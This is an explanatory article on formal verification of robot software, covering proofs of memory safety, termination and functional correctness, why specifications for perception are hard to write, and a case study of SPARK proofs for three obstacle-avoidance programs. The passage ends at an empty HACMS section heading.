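# Formal verification of robot software: why proofs of correct perception lag behind proofs of memory safety

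## What can be proved about a robot's software

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a stated property for every input the property covers. Testing checks the program's output only for chosen inputs, so it can miss errors on inputs nobody thought of. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction from a software verification company, compares the idea to Pythagoras' theorem, which is proved for all right triangles without measuring each one.

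Robots are obvious candidates for formal verification because they work near people, and nobody can test in advance every room, pedestrian and lighting condition they will meet. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey the field and argue that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such machines are correct. Engineers can now prove that large bodies of robot code never read outside an array, never crash and always finish, but they can seldom prove that the same code correctly perceives the robot's surroundings.

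### From sensor to motor

A robot's software is a chain of programs that process numbers from sensors, including cameras, laser rangefinders and wheel counters. Perception software turns those numbers into estimates of the robot's position on a map and its surroundings, such as where the walls are and whether the shape ahead is a person. Planning software uses the estimates to choose a route or manoeuvre. Control software converts the plan into speed or force commands for the motors, many times a second. As the robot moves, the cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

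Real systems do not always separate perception, planning and control. Trojanek and Eder, in *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms*, studied three obstacle-avoidance programs that take range readings from a laser or a ring of sonars and output a forward speed and a turning speed. Each program does a little of all three in about a thousand lines of code.

People write much of a robot's software by hand, as explicit instructions that another person can read. Perception from camera images is the usual exception, because it relies on neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) expects many robots to need both kinds of software, such as rule-based planning alongside learned vision. He advises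 using learned parts only for tasks that are hard to write explicit rules for, because their decisions are much harder to inspect. Some newer robots instead use a single network to turn camera images into motor commands.

Ordinary code still has to run a robot's neural network. Its loops fetch the weights, multiply them by the inputs and store the results, and they can contain the same bugs as any other loops. An engineer could prove that all of them are free of memory errors, but this would not show whether the network can recognise a pedestrian.

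### A function that finds the nearest obstacle

A much simpler piece of perception, with no learning in it at all, is enough to show where proofs stop. ROBOTIS's *LDS-01* is a small laser scanner for the TurtleBot3 robots. It turns about five times a second and measures distances from 120 to 3,500 millimetres in steps of one degree, so one turn yields 360 numbers. A robot that wants to know when to brake might pass them to this function:

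```
best := scan[1]
for j from 2 to 360:
    if scan[j] < best then best := scan[j]
return best
```

An engineer might want to establish four claims about it:

- **The bounds claim:** the function never reads outside the array.
- **The termination claim:** it finishes.
- **The smallest-value claim:** it returns the smallest value in the array.
- **The obstacle claim:** that value is the distance to the nearest physical obstacle.

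### Contracts, invariants and tools

A proof shows that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For a single function, the specification is usually a contract consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must be true when another part of the program calls the function. If it is, the postcondition must be true when the function returns.

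Trojanek and Eder give a small example, a routine that forces a number *x* into the interval from *min* to *max*. The precondition is *min* ≤ *max* and the postcondition is *min* ≤ *x* ≤ *max*. A routine that ignored its input and always set *x* to *min* would also satisfy this contract. The contract therefore protects later code from an out-of-range value but doesn't fully specify what the routine is meant to do.

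The nearest-obstacle function needs a stronger postcondition. Writing *m* for the result, it has two parts:

- *m* ≤ scan[*j*] for every *j* from 1 to 360;
- *m* = scan[*j*] for at least one such *j*.

Without the second part, a function that always returned zero would pass.

A proof about a loop needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the loop. Here a suitable invariant is that, once the loop has processed reading *j*, `best` is no larger than any of the first *j* readings and equals one of them. This is true before the loop starts, when `best` is the first reading. Each pass preserves it. If the new reading is smaller than `best`, it replaces `best` and is smaller than every earlier reading. If not, `best` stays the same and is still no larger than any reading so far. When *j* reaches 360, the invariant is the postcondition, which proves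 that `best` is the smallest value for every possible array of 360 whole numbers.

Proof tools follow much the same argument, but they rarely find the invariant on their own. GNATprove is AdaCore's proof tool for the programming language SPARK. In one of AdaCore's *Loop Examples*, a loop adds 1 to a variable *N* times, and GNATprove cannot prove that the variable has grown by *N* until the programmer writes the invariant. With suitable invariants, it also proves a function that finds the largest element of an array, the mirror image of the function above. GNATprove can handle some very short loops without an invariant by writing out every pass in full, but AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* puts the limit at fewer than 20 passes, and a laser scan needs 359.

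GNATprove is an example of deductive proof, in which a tool turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and hands them to automatic solvers. There are three other main techniques:

- Abstract interpretation follows the program with descriptions of values, such as "*j* lies between 2 and 360", in place of the values themselves. That is ideal for the bounds claim and not much use for the smallest-value claim.
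- Bounded model checking examines every execution up to a fixed number of steps, so it can miss an error that lies further on, although a bound of 359 passes would cover this loop completely.
- With a proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle, a person constructs the proof and the software checks each step, which allows for very ambitious theorems and takes a lot of skilled labour.

A verification tool is sound if it never reports a property as proved when some execution could violate it. A sound tool can still raise false alarms, because it may fail to prove a property that holds. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* warns that automatic solvers have the most difficulty with non-linear integer arithmetic and with floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate decimals. Robot code uses floating-point numbers heavily. A sound result also depends on assumptions, including that the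 compiler and processor work correctly and that callers meet the preconditions.

### What the program-level claims amount to

**Memory safety** means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. The bounds claim is an example, and it is easy to prove if the array has 360 places, since *j* runs from 2 to 360. But *LaserScan*, the standard scan format in the widely used open-source framework Robot Operating System (ROS), defines the readings as an array with no fixed length. On the LDS-02 scanner, according to ROBOTIS, the sampling rate is fixed and the angle between readings can vary with the speed of rotation. Faster rotation can therefore produce fewer than 360 readings, and the function would then read past the end of the array.

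Another scanner from ROBOTIS takes a reading every 0.9 degrees, or 400 per turn. With that scanner, the function would be memory-safe but would skip the last 36 degrees of the circle. So either every caller has to meet the precondition that the array holds exactly 360 readings, or the programmer rewrites the loop to use the array's actual length.

**Absence of run-time errors** means memory safety plus freedom from errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and invalid arguments, such as taking the square root of a negative number. The nearest-obstacle function only compares and copies values, so few of these additional errors can occur in it. Many more can occur in navigation code that computes angles and distances.

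**Termination** means that the program always finishes or, for a controller meant to run continuously, that each cycle finishes. A loop that counts from 2 to 360 will end. For a loop that runs until some condition changes, the programmer supplies a loop variant, a non-negative whole number that decreases on every pass, so the loop must eventually stop. Trojanek and Eder distinguish partial correctness, which means the result is right if the program returns, from total correctness, which also guarantees that it returns. Neither limits how long the program takes. A function that took an hour to process each scan from the LDS-01 would still satisfy the termination claim, even though the sensor starts a new scan roughly every 200 milliseconds.

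**Functional correctness** means that the output matches the specification. The smallest-value claim is one such property, and for whole numbers the invariant above proves it. However, ROS scans hold floating-point numbers, some of which are not distances. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* specifies that a sensor driver reports minus infinity for an object too close to measure, plus infinity when no signal returns and there is probably no object in range, and NaN ("not a number") for an invalid reading.

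These values can stop the four-line function from returning a usable distance. A single minus infinity becomes the answer unless the scan begins with a NaN. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN in first place stays in `best` and the function returns it, even with a wall half a metre ahead. A NaN anywhere else has no effect.

If the function is repaired to return the smallest *valid* value, a tool could prove that it meets its specification, but it could still miss an object touching the robot. Under the ROS message definition, readings outside the sensor's stated range should be discarded. That includes minus infinity, the only reading that signals an object right up against the sensor. A function that discards it may return the distance to a wall two metres away while the robot is touching a chair. The sample code from Open Robotics handles the too-close case in a separate branch,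 so the program can treat it as a reason to stop.

Either choice gives a function that can be proved correct, but the proof doesn't show which choice was wise. Software engineers distinguish between verification and validation. In the computer scientist Barry Boehm's informal version, quoted by Luckcuck, verification is the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation is the question of whether it is the right product.

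### How far to go: the SPARK levels

Few projects try to prove everything. SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features proof tools can't handle, comes with a scale of five levels for deciding how much to prove. Each level includes the guarantees of the ones below it. AdaCore developed the scale in 2016 with the electronics group Thales, according to SoS-VO's *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK*, and other companies have adopted it. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of its process for automotive software, uses the same names for the levels.

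| Level | What it establishes | For the nearest-obstacle function |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | None of the four claims |
| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and touches shared data only as intended | `best` has a value before the first comparison; the function returns if no run-time error occurs |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | The bounds claim and, with it, the termination claim |
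| Gold | Selected key properties | For example, that the result always lies within the sensor's range |
| Platinum | Contracts that cover the full functional requirements | The smallest-value claim |

AdaCore recommends silver as the default for critical software, gold for the parts with specific safety or security properties, and platinum only where the stakes are highest. Few projects reach platinum, and those that do usually reach it only for small parts of an application. Even at silver, the analysis does not cover a program running out of memory.

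Silver, gold and platinum all use the tool in the same mode, but differ in how much the programmer has chosen to write in the contracts. Even platinum therefore proves only what the written requirements state. A competent programmer could reach platinum for this function in an afternoon if the requirement is "return the smallest reading", but no level covers "return the distance to the nearest obstacle".

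### The claim about the world

Suppose the robot stands two metres from the nearest wall of an empty room. The smallest value in the scan is 2,000, and the function returns it. Somebody then fixes a shelf 40 centimetres deep to that wall, just above the flat plane in which the laser turns. The scanner sends the same 360 numbers, and the function again returns 2,000. The bounds, termination and smallest-value claims still hold, but the obstacle claim is now false because the nearest obstacle is about 1.6 metres away, at a height where a tall enough robot would hit it.

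The code and the array are the same in both rooms, so a tool that examines only the program cannot tell the rooms apart, and no function of the same 360 numbers could be right in both. The true distance to the obstacle is not a variable in the program. It is part of the world state, the physical facts that perception is meant to estimate.

An engineer can bring true distances into the proof by assuming a bound on the sensor's error. Let *d*[*j*] be the true distance in direction *j*, and assume that every reading is within *e* of it. Then the smallest reading is within *e* of the smallest true distance. It is at most the reading in the direction of the nearest object, which is no more than that object's distance plus *e*. It is also at least the smallest true distance minus *e*, because every reading is at least its own true distance minus *e*. ROBOTIS rates the LDS-01 at ±15 millimetres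 for distances under half a metre and ±5% from there to 3.5 metres, so *e* is at most 175 millimetres and the function's result is off by at most that much.

This is a theorem that a proof tool could check. All the difficulty is in the assumption, which is false in the room with the shelf if "obstacle" includes anything the robot can hit. The assumption can also be false on a bare floor, because neighbouring beams are about six centimetres apart at 3.5 metres and a thin chair leg may stand between them.

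For perception software, "functional correctness" covers two tasks. The first is ordinary program verification, which means proving that the output matches a specification written in terms of the program's inputs. The second is establishing that those inputs relate to the robot's surroundings in the way assumed, which requires knowing how the sensor behaves and where the robot will be used.

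## Why memory safety has a ready-made specification and perception does not

The nearest-obstacle function contains the comparison `scan[j] < best`. Anyone who knows the programming language can tell that this is unsafe if *j* is below 1 or above the length of the array, without knowing that the numbers are distances, that a laser produced them or that a robot will brake because of them. Stating the obstacle claim, however, requires describing the room.

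### One rule for every program

The definition of a programming language specifies what each operation requires. Reading from an array requires an index within the array's bounds, and division requires a nonzero divisor. A proof tool can generate such a condition for each operation in a program, regardless of the program's purpose. The programmer may have to add invariants and preconditions before the proof succeeds, but does not have to work out what memory safety means for that program.

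Every quantity in these conditions is part of the program's own state. The index and the array's length both exist in memory when the program reads the array, so a programmer can compare them first and skip the read if the index is out of range. A program therefore always has a memory-safe version, even if that version does something unhelpful when the check fails.

Functional correctness takes more work because somebody has to write a specification, such as "return the smallest valid reading". That specification still refers to the array and the result, which a tool can find in the code.

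### The formal perception specification

A specification for perception needs several ingredients from outside the program:

- *W* is the set of world states in the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and objects for which engineers design the robot.
- *R*(*w*) is the set of readings that a world state *w* can produce. This is the sensor model.
- *h*(*w*) is the true value of the quantity that the program should estimate.
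- *e* is the largest acceptable error.

If *f*(*s*) is the program's output for a reading *s*, the specification is:

For every *w* in *W* and every *s* in *R*(*w*), |*f*(*s*) − *h*(*w*)| ≤ *e*.

For the laser scanner, *w* covers the robot's position and everything in the room, *s* is an array of 360 numbers, and *h*(*w*) is the distance to the nearest thing the robot could hit. Only *f* is code. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) defines perception in much the same way, as a function from sensor observations to estimates of part of the world state, but its function also takes earlier estimates as input. The specification above covers that case if *s* stands for all the sensor readings so far.

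The sensor model is usually the hardest part to write down. The maker of a rangefinder can publish an error bound for each beam, but no comparable formula gives the set of photographs a camera could take of a street. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) considers the requirement that a car detect every pedestrian in every image, whatever the weather or camera angle. In logic, this requirement becomes "∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))", where the first question mark stands for the set of images and the second for the property. Any array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. The property also can't mention the pedestrians in an image unless something has already found them, and an exact method for finding them would be a finished perception system.

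Defining the objects in logic does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries defining a pedestrian as an object with two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, all connected. This replaces one undefined word with four, because "leg" has no definition in terms of pixels either. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since a person standing behind a parked car may show no legs, and an automated car must still avoid that person.

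According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), engineers can specify only part of the range of situations a car will meet, so the data they collect to represent that range have the same gaps.

An engineer can always pick some definition of *R*(*w*). If it is too narrow, the proof may succeed but leave out readings the robot will receive. If it is too wide, no program can meet the specification. For example, a definition that allowed every pixel array would require the program to find a pedestrian in pure noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that most verification research had avoided this problem by checking properties that do not require describing a set of images, such as whether small changes to an input alter the output.

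Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator to supply the missing definition. It draws an image *g*(*w*) from parameters *w*, which might include the weather and the number and positions of the pedestrians. The requirement becomes |*f*(*g*(*w*)) − *h*(*w*)| ≤ *e* for every setting of the parameters, and "pedestrian" means whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one. Their example uses small black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide. The network must output a command to change direction whenever a white pixel appears in the bottom half.

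In a simple simulator where an obstacle is a pixel, "obstacle" has an exact definition. For a realistic simulator, somebody would have to translate the image-drawing software into logic, a task that Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave for later. A proof of correct perception would then apply to every scene the simulator can draw, far more than any test could cover, but its relevance to a real street would depend on how real the images look and how well they cover different situations.

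### When no program can be right

Even with a perfect sensor model, a correct program may not exist. If two world states *w*₁ and *w*₂ in *W* can both produce the same reading *s*, and *h*(*w*₁) and *h*(*w*₂) differ by more than 2*e*, then no program meets the specification.

To prove this, suppose that some program *f* did meet it. Its answer *f*(*s*) would have to lie within *e* of both true values, which gives

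|*h*(*w*₁) − *h*(*w*₂)| ≤ |*h*(*w*₁) − *f*(*s*)| + |*f*(*s*) − *h*(*w*₂)| ≤ *e* + *e* = 2*e*.

This contradicts the assumption that the true values differ by more than 2*e*. The argument does not depend on how *f* works, so it applies to four lines of code and to the largest neural network.

In the two rooms from the previous section, the same reading corresponds to true distances of 2,000 and about 1,600 millimetres, so no program can guarantee an error below 200 millimetres in both. This means no program can guarantee the 175-millimetre bound calculated in that section if the operating conditions include shelves above the scanning plane.

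The converse also holds for a single number such as a distance. If the true values in any two world states that share a reading differ by at most 2*e*, all the possible true values for that reading fit in an interval no longer than 2*e*. A function that returns the midpoint of that interval is always within *e* of the true value. For the two rooms it would return 1,800 millimetres, which is 200 too short in one and 200 too long in the other. This shows only that a suitable function exists, and an engineer might still be unable to find it or run it fast enough.

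Rabiee and Biswas draw a related distinction between two sources of uncertainty. One is a shortcoming of the perception software, as when a network trained on outdoor scenes is used indoors. The other is noise or parts of the scene that the sensor cannot observe, and they point out that a better perception function cannot reduce this uncertainty.

Engineers can avoid the ambiguity limit by changing the hardware or the specification. A second laser at shelf height would produce different readings in the two rooms. A warehouse could ban overhanging shelves, which would remove one of the rooms from *W*. Or the specification could require only that the program never overestimate the distance. The program could then report the shortest distance consistent with the reading, but if *W* allows an undetectable obstacle at any range, that distance is zero and the robot never moves.

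### Undecidability and neural networks

A common explanation for the difficulty of verification is that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. Memory safety is one such question. If we add a line that reads outside an array to the end of any program *P* that uses no arrays, the new program is memory-safe exactly when *P* never finishes. A perfect checker for memory safety could therefore decide whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out.

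The same argument shows that functional correctness is also undecidable. If the added line returns the smallest reading instead, the new program always delivers its answer exactly when *P* finishes. Engineers get around both problems by writing code in a style that tools can handle and supplying invariants where necessary. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why they often succeed with memory safety and seldom with perception.

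Neural networks might seem a better explanation, but the code that runs them is often easier to prove safe than ordinary navigation code. In a feed-forward network, data pass once through a fixed sequence of layers. A typical layer computes each output as

*y*[*i*] = max(0, *b*[*i*] + *a*[*i*,1]·*x*[1] + … + *a*[*i*,*n*]·*x*[*n*]),

where the *x* values are the layer's inputs and training has fixed the weights *a* and *b*. The program needs two nested loops, one over the outputs and one over the inputs. Their limits are the sizes of the layer, which an engineer chose when designing the network. Every image therefore takes the same number of steps and uses the same positions in the arrays, so the bounds and termination claims are easy to prove.

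The memory-safety proof does not depend on the network's weights, because they are never used as an array index or a loop limit. If an engineer set them all to zero, the network would give the same answer for every picture and the proof would still be valid. The proof therefore cannot show what the trained network recognises. Overflow is a partial exception among run-time errors, because very large weights can produce sums too big for a floating-point number.

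In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan used a commercial bug-finding tool to examine the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code and many places where the program released memory without checking that this was valid. The last fault could leave the network running with wrong but plausible weights. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could also use the same image buffer at once, which might make the detector miss an object. Fixing such faults prevents coding errors from making a good network fail, but it does not improve a network that has learned to detect objects poorly.

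Engineers can sometimes write a specification for a learned component. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which other researchers proved several safety properties. The network's inputs include the position of the other aircraft, so the researchers could write requirements directly as constraints on inputs and outputs. Nobody can write the obstacle claim that way, even though the nearest-obstacle function involves no learning. Engineers can write such constraints only when the inputs already represent what the requirement describes. Verifying large networks also takes a lot of computation, but a faster solver would still need a specification to check them against.

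### Examples and partial specifications

Each training example pairs a sensor reading with the true answer, so the examples specify a network's correct answer only for those readings. Infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of examples. For instance, a program that stored the training images with their answers and output "no pedestrian" for every other image would match every example.

According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, the data, the architecture and the measure of error used in training do not together fully specify the resulting network. The same paper describes the lack of an explicit specification as an advantage of deep learning, because it makes the method suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. Several groups have instead tried to specify parts of the perception task.

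Invariance under image changes usually takes the form of local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for every image within a set distance of a chosen one. This requirement can be stated without defining a pedestrian, but a network that is wrong about the chosen image can meet it by giving the same wrong answer for all the neighbouring images. Khlaaf and Ryan also object that the neighbourhoods in current use are arbitrary and that nobody can list all the images around which the answer should be stable.

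Requiring the same stability everywhere would be too strong. If any two pixel arrays within a distance *δ* of each other had to receive the same answer, then a photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of an empty road would also have to receive the same answer, because a series of steps of size *δ* connects them. Only a network that gave every image the same answer would pass. The requirement has to stop applying somewhere between the two photographs, and choosing where requires knowing what the images show.

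Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that many of the most important invariances concern time. For example, an object should not vanish between frames, and its movement should be physically plausible. Tools for verifying control systems handle time well but usually work with only a few variables, such as positions and speeds. Tools for verifying image networks can handle thousands of inputs but do not account for time.

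Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a version made for perception, can also refer to the objects in a scene and their positions in two or three dimensions. An engineer might use it to require that any pedestrian detected near the middle of one frame also be detected in the next. This catches a detector that loses the pedestrian between frames, but catching one that never detects the pedestrian requires the true positions for comparison.

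*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a separate network to recognise a concept such as a stop sign, and using that network as the concept's definition. An engineer can then require the driving network to slow down whenever the second network recognises a stop sign. The paper suggests that certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these specification networks. A proof of this kind establishes a relation between two networks, so if snow covers the sign and both miss it, the driving network has still met the specification.

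*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a change to an image should not affect a machine's decision if it does not affect a person's. The researchers measured the visible damage from each change on a scale from 0 to 1, then showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. The eight kinds of change included frost, blur, brightness and JPEG compression. For each kind, the researchers estimated how much damage people tolerated before their performance fell significantly.

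This produced two requirements. Within the tolerated range, a network's accuracy should not fall, and its answers should stay as consistent as they are under minimal changes. For frost, the limits of that range were 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for consistency. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found that none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall in accuracy ranged from about 0.1 to 8 percentage points.

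These requirements are precise and cover changes far larger than those in most robustness proofs, but they concern averages over a set of images. The researchers checked them by sampling, so a network could pass and still miss a particular car that everyone can see. It could also pass with poor accuracy if it was no worse on the altered images. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network meets the accuracy requirement by getting a third of the images right both before and after the change. The limits also depend on the images. For the low-resolution pictures in a second dataset, the limit for frost was only 0.61.

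*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts with reference images. A pretrained encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give similar scenes similar embeddings. To define "object not grasped", an engineer supplies images of an empty gripper. The condition holds when the embedding of the current camera image is within a threshold distance of the embedding of at least one reference image. The engineer can then combine such conditions with the usual temporal operators.

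In one example, the specification is that the object is never grasped, and the threshold for the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.409. Over four frames, that distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold, which counts as a violation, and the gripper has indeed closed on the object in that frame.

Kapoor and colleagues use the logic in a run-time monitor, a small program that checks a property while the robot operates. They scored its verdicts against the true state using F1, which combines missed events and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on basic tasks with a simulated car. On recordings of real robot arms, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a vision-language model given the same recordings. In one of the five recordings, the monitor got the order of events wrong because the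 encoder gave different stages of the task similar embeddings.

The temporal part of this logic has an exact meaning, but the basic conditions mean "close to these pictures, according to this encoder". The specification therefore can't distinguish two situations that the encoder doesn't separate. Kapoor and colleagues list this dependence on the encoder as a limitation, along with the difficulty of explaining the conditions in human terms.

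In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose writing the specification as a contract on what perception passes to the rest of the system. They argue that because safety requirements concern objects and their relations, perception should report objects explicitly, with a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable. It should also be able to report "unknown". They still list writing specifications among the open research problems, and they describe these contracts as records of assumptions and intended properties, not guarantees in themselves.

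### Can a proof reach the physical world?

In 2024, participants on the forum LessWrong debated whether proofs can guarantee anything about physical systems, in response to proposals to make powerful AI safe by formal methods. One proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made stronger claims in 2023, including some about drones.

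Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their work did not cover the physical process of landing, or even rule out a short circuit stopping the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even a perfect software proof would leave the other 80%. He adds that no one has proved that autonomous cars will not crash, because the cars' models of the world are only rough approximations.

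Omohundro replied that engineers already handle this problem well. Bridge builders have equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know when these apply. If somebody writes the rules in a formal proof language, a computer can check that a design follows them, and anyone can verify the result without trusting the designer. He also argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees a proof of anything that is true in every model of a given set of axioms but cannot show that the axioms describe a particular street.

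Another participant gave the example of a ship's power supply. It is too complicated to model at the level of basic physics, it never fails in a circuit diagram, and no level in between is obviously correct. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough.

Dickson and Omohundro disagree less about robots than the tone of the debate suggests. Omohundro said that formal methods might someday help cars navigate cities, but that he and Tegmark were not proposing this. Dickson expects proofs about approximate world models to keep making cars and drones safer. Both can accept a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot is safe", but they disagree about how much confidence anyone can have in the assumptions.

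A proof about the physical world depends on assumptions, and some are easier to test than others. A technician can test whether a laser reading is within 5% of the distance along its beam, much as an engineer tests a sample of steel for a bridge. Nobody can similarly test whether a set contains every image a camera could take of a pedestrian. Bridge engineering is therefore good evidence that proofs can be useful in the physical world, but it gives little reason to think they can soon cover open-ended vision.

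Fulton and colleagues give an example in which a safety proof makes only a narrow assumption about perception. A car at position *x* approaches a stop sign at position *m* with speed *v* and maximum braking *b*. If *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) at the start, a proof tool can show that the controller never lets the car pass the sign, however long it drives. The proof treats *m* as a known number, but a real car has to estimate it from camera images. They suggest writing requirements for vision with the control task in mind and checking the model's assumptions continually while the car drives. For this controller, the vision system only has to find the sign and avoid placing it farther away than it is.

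## Proofs that robot code cannot crash or hang

Engineers can prove that software has no run-time errors without defining a pedestrian or a stop sign. They have done so for working robot and aircraft software, sometimes for more than 100,000 lines at once. One of the most detailed accounts for ground robots covers much smaller programs. In 2014, Trojanek and Eder rewrote three obstacle-avoidance programs in SPARK and tried to prove that they contain no run-time errors.

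### Three navigation programs

The programs implement the Vector Field Histogram (VFH+), Nearness Diagram (ND) and Smooth Nearness-Diagram (SND) methods. All three came from Player/Stage, the usual software platform in mobile-robot research before ROS. Trojanek and Eder chose old, stable code to expose weaknesses in software that people assumed was well tested. They first tried several verification tools for C and C++ and concluded that none could handle real robot code without a lot of extra annotation.

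They then translated the algorithms by hand and kept the 2,038 lines of C++ that connect them to the robot. The 2,760 translated lines of C and C++ grew to 3,527 lines of SPARK, mainly because SPARK is wordier. The translation also removed pointers, memory allocation while the robot is running, and a separate thread in SND.

Trojanek and Eder found the bugs before proving anything. An Ada compiler can insert a check before each risky operation, and they ran the translated programs with these checks through standard scenarios in a simulator. VFH+ read array element −1 every time it started. In C, such a read returns whatever is in memory just before the array, so the original program had run for years without anyone noticing the error. VFH+ also called mathematical functions with invalid arguments. SND computed a direction to the goal that is undefined once the robot has arrived, which produced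 a NaN. Neither the invalid arguments nor the NaN changed the robot's final speed commands. ND showed no errors.

AdaCore's *Using SPARK to Prove AoRTE in Robot Navigation Software* (2014) reports that the later proof work found no further errors, although it uncovered unstated assumptions about the programs' parameters. The case therefore supports run-time checks at least as strongly as proof, though proof also covers situations that nobody simulated.

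### From an array access to a proof obligation

GNATprove must prove one logical formula, called a proof obligation, for each operation that could fail. For the read `scan[j]` in the nearest-obstacle function, the formula is "if 2 ≤ *j* ≤ 360, then 1 ≤ *j* ≤ 360". The condition comes from the loop's limits and the conclusion from the size of the array, so the programmer doesn't need to add anything.

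Navigation code often has to compute an index. Suppose a program divides the robot's surroundings into 72 sectors of five degrees and looks up the sector for a direction *a*, in whole degrees:

```
k := floor(a / 5) + 1
x := sector[k]
```

The tool works backwards from the read:

1. The read is safe if 1 ≤ *k* ≤ 72.
2. Before the first line runs, that condition is 1 ≤ floor(*a*/5) + 1 ≤ 72, because this is the value *k* is about to receive.
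3. For whole numbers, this simplifies to 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 359.
4. A solver searches for a value of *a* that fits everything the program guarantees about it but violates this condition. If the solver shows that there is none, the obligation is proved.

If *a* is an ordinary integer, the search immediately finds a counterexample and the tool reports a possible error. If the programmer has declared *a* with a type that only allows values from 0 to 359, the obligation follows from the declaration, but each assignment to *a* then requires a proof that the new value is in range. A calculation that could produce 360 degrees, which would point to a nonexistent sector 73, fails this check.

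Trojanek and Eder expressed most of the information needed for the proofs through number ranges like this one. Their explicit annotations made up less than 5% of the code.

Termination proofs use the loop variant. This loop looks for the first reading of at least a metre:

```
j := 1
while j < 360 and scan[j] < 1000:
    j := j + 1
```

A suitable variant is 360 − *j*. It is positive at the start of every pass, because the loop continues only while *j* is below 360. Each pass reduces the variant by one. The tool checks both facts, which together limit the loop to 359 passes.

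Some loops that look equally harmless can hang. A common way to bring an angle into the normal range is to subtract 2π until the result is no larger than π. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so subtracting 6.28 from a billion gives a billion again, and the loop never ends. Trying to find a variant would expose the problem. SND uses a remainder function instead. Trojanek and Eder report termination proofs for SND and VFH+, but not for ND.

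The three programs needed only 20 loop invariants in total. Trojanek and Eder remark that invariants are notoriously hard to formulate when they must describe a loop's result, but were easy to write, or even unnecessary, for proving the loop body safe. In the nearest-obstacle function, for example, only the smallest-value claim needs the invariant about `best`. Functional correctness is therefore harder to prove than run-time safety even when the specification doesn't involve the outside world.

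### How complete the proofs were

| | VFH+ | ND | SND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C or C++ | 782 | 1,037 | 941 |
| Lines of SPARK | 918 | 1,426 | 1,183 |
| Proof obligations | 748 | 540 | 375 |
| Proved automatically | 701 | 483 | 366 |
| Time per cycle, original code | 646 µs | 83 µs | 165 µs |
| SPARK with run-time checks | 2,567 µs | 318 µs | 752 µs |
| SPARK without checks | 892 µs | 174 µs | 493 µs |
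| SPARK without checks, C mathematics library | 861 µs | 85 µs | 449 µs |

Trojanek and Eder regard the proof as complete only for SND, whose code was the clearest of the three. They examined its nine remaining obligations by hand. Three involved trigonometry and were checked on paper, and two exposed assumptions about the program's parameters that the original programmers had not written down. The others came from the remainder function and from requirements of a SPARK library.

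A larger exception is floating-point arithmetic. The solvers usually ran out of time on it, so Trojanek and Eder assumed that floating-point operations are exact and never overflow. Overflow checks account for 140 of SND's 375 obligations, so more than a third rest on an assumption. Trojanek and Eder acknowledge that the code could still overflow.

The run-time checks made the programs about four times slower, but the slowest cycle took only 2.6 milliseconds on a desktop PC, far less than the LDS-01's 200 milliseconds between scans. Once a proof is complete, an engineer can switch the checks off. ND then ran as fast as the original with the C mathematics library, while SND remained almost three times slower because the compiler optimised its SPARK data structures less effectively.

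### HACMS: an aircraft under attack

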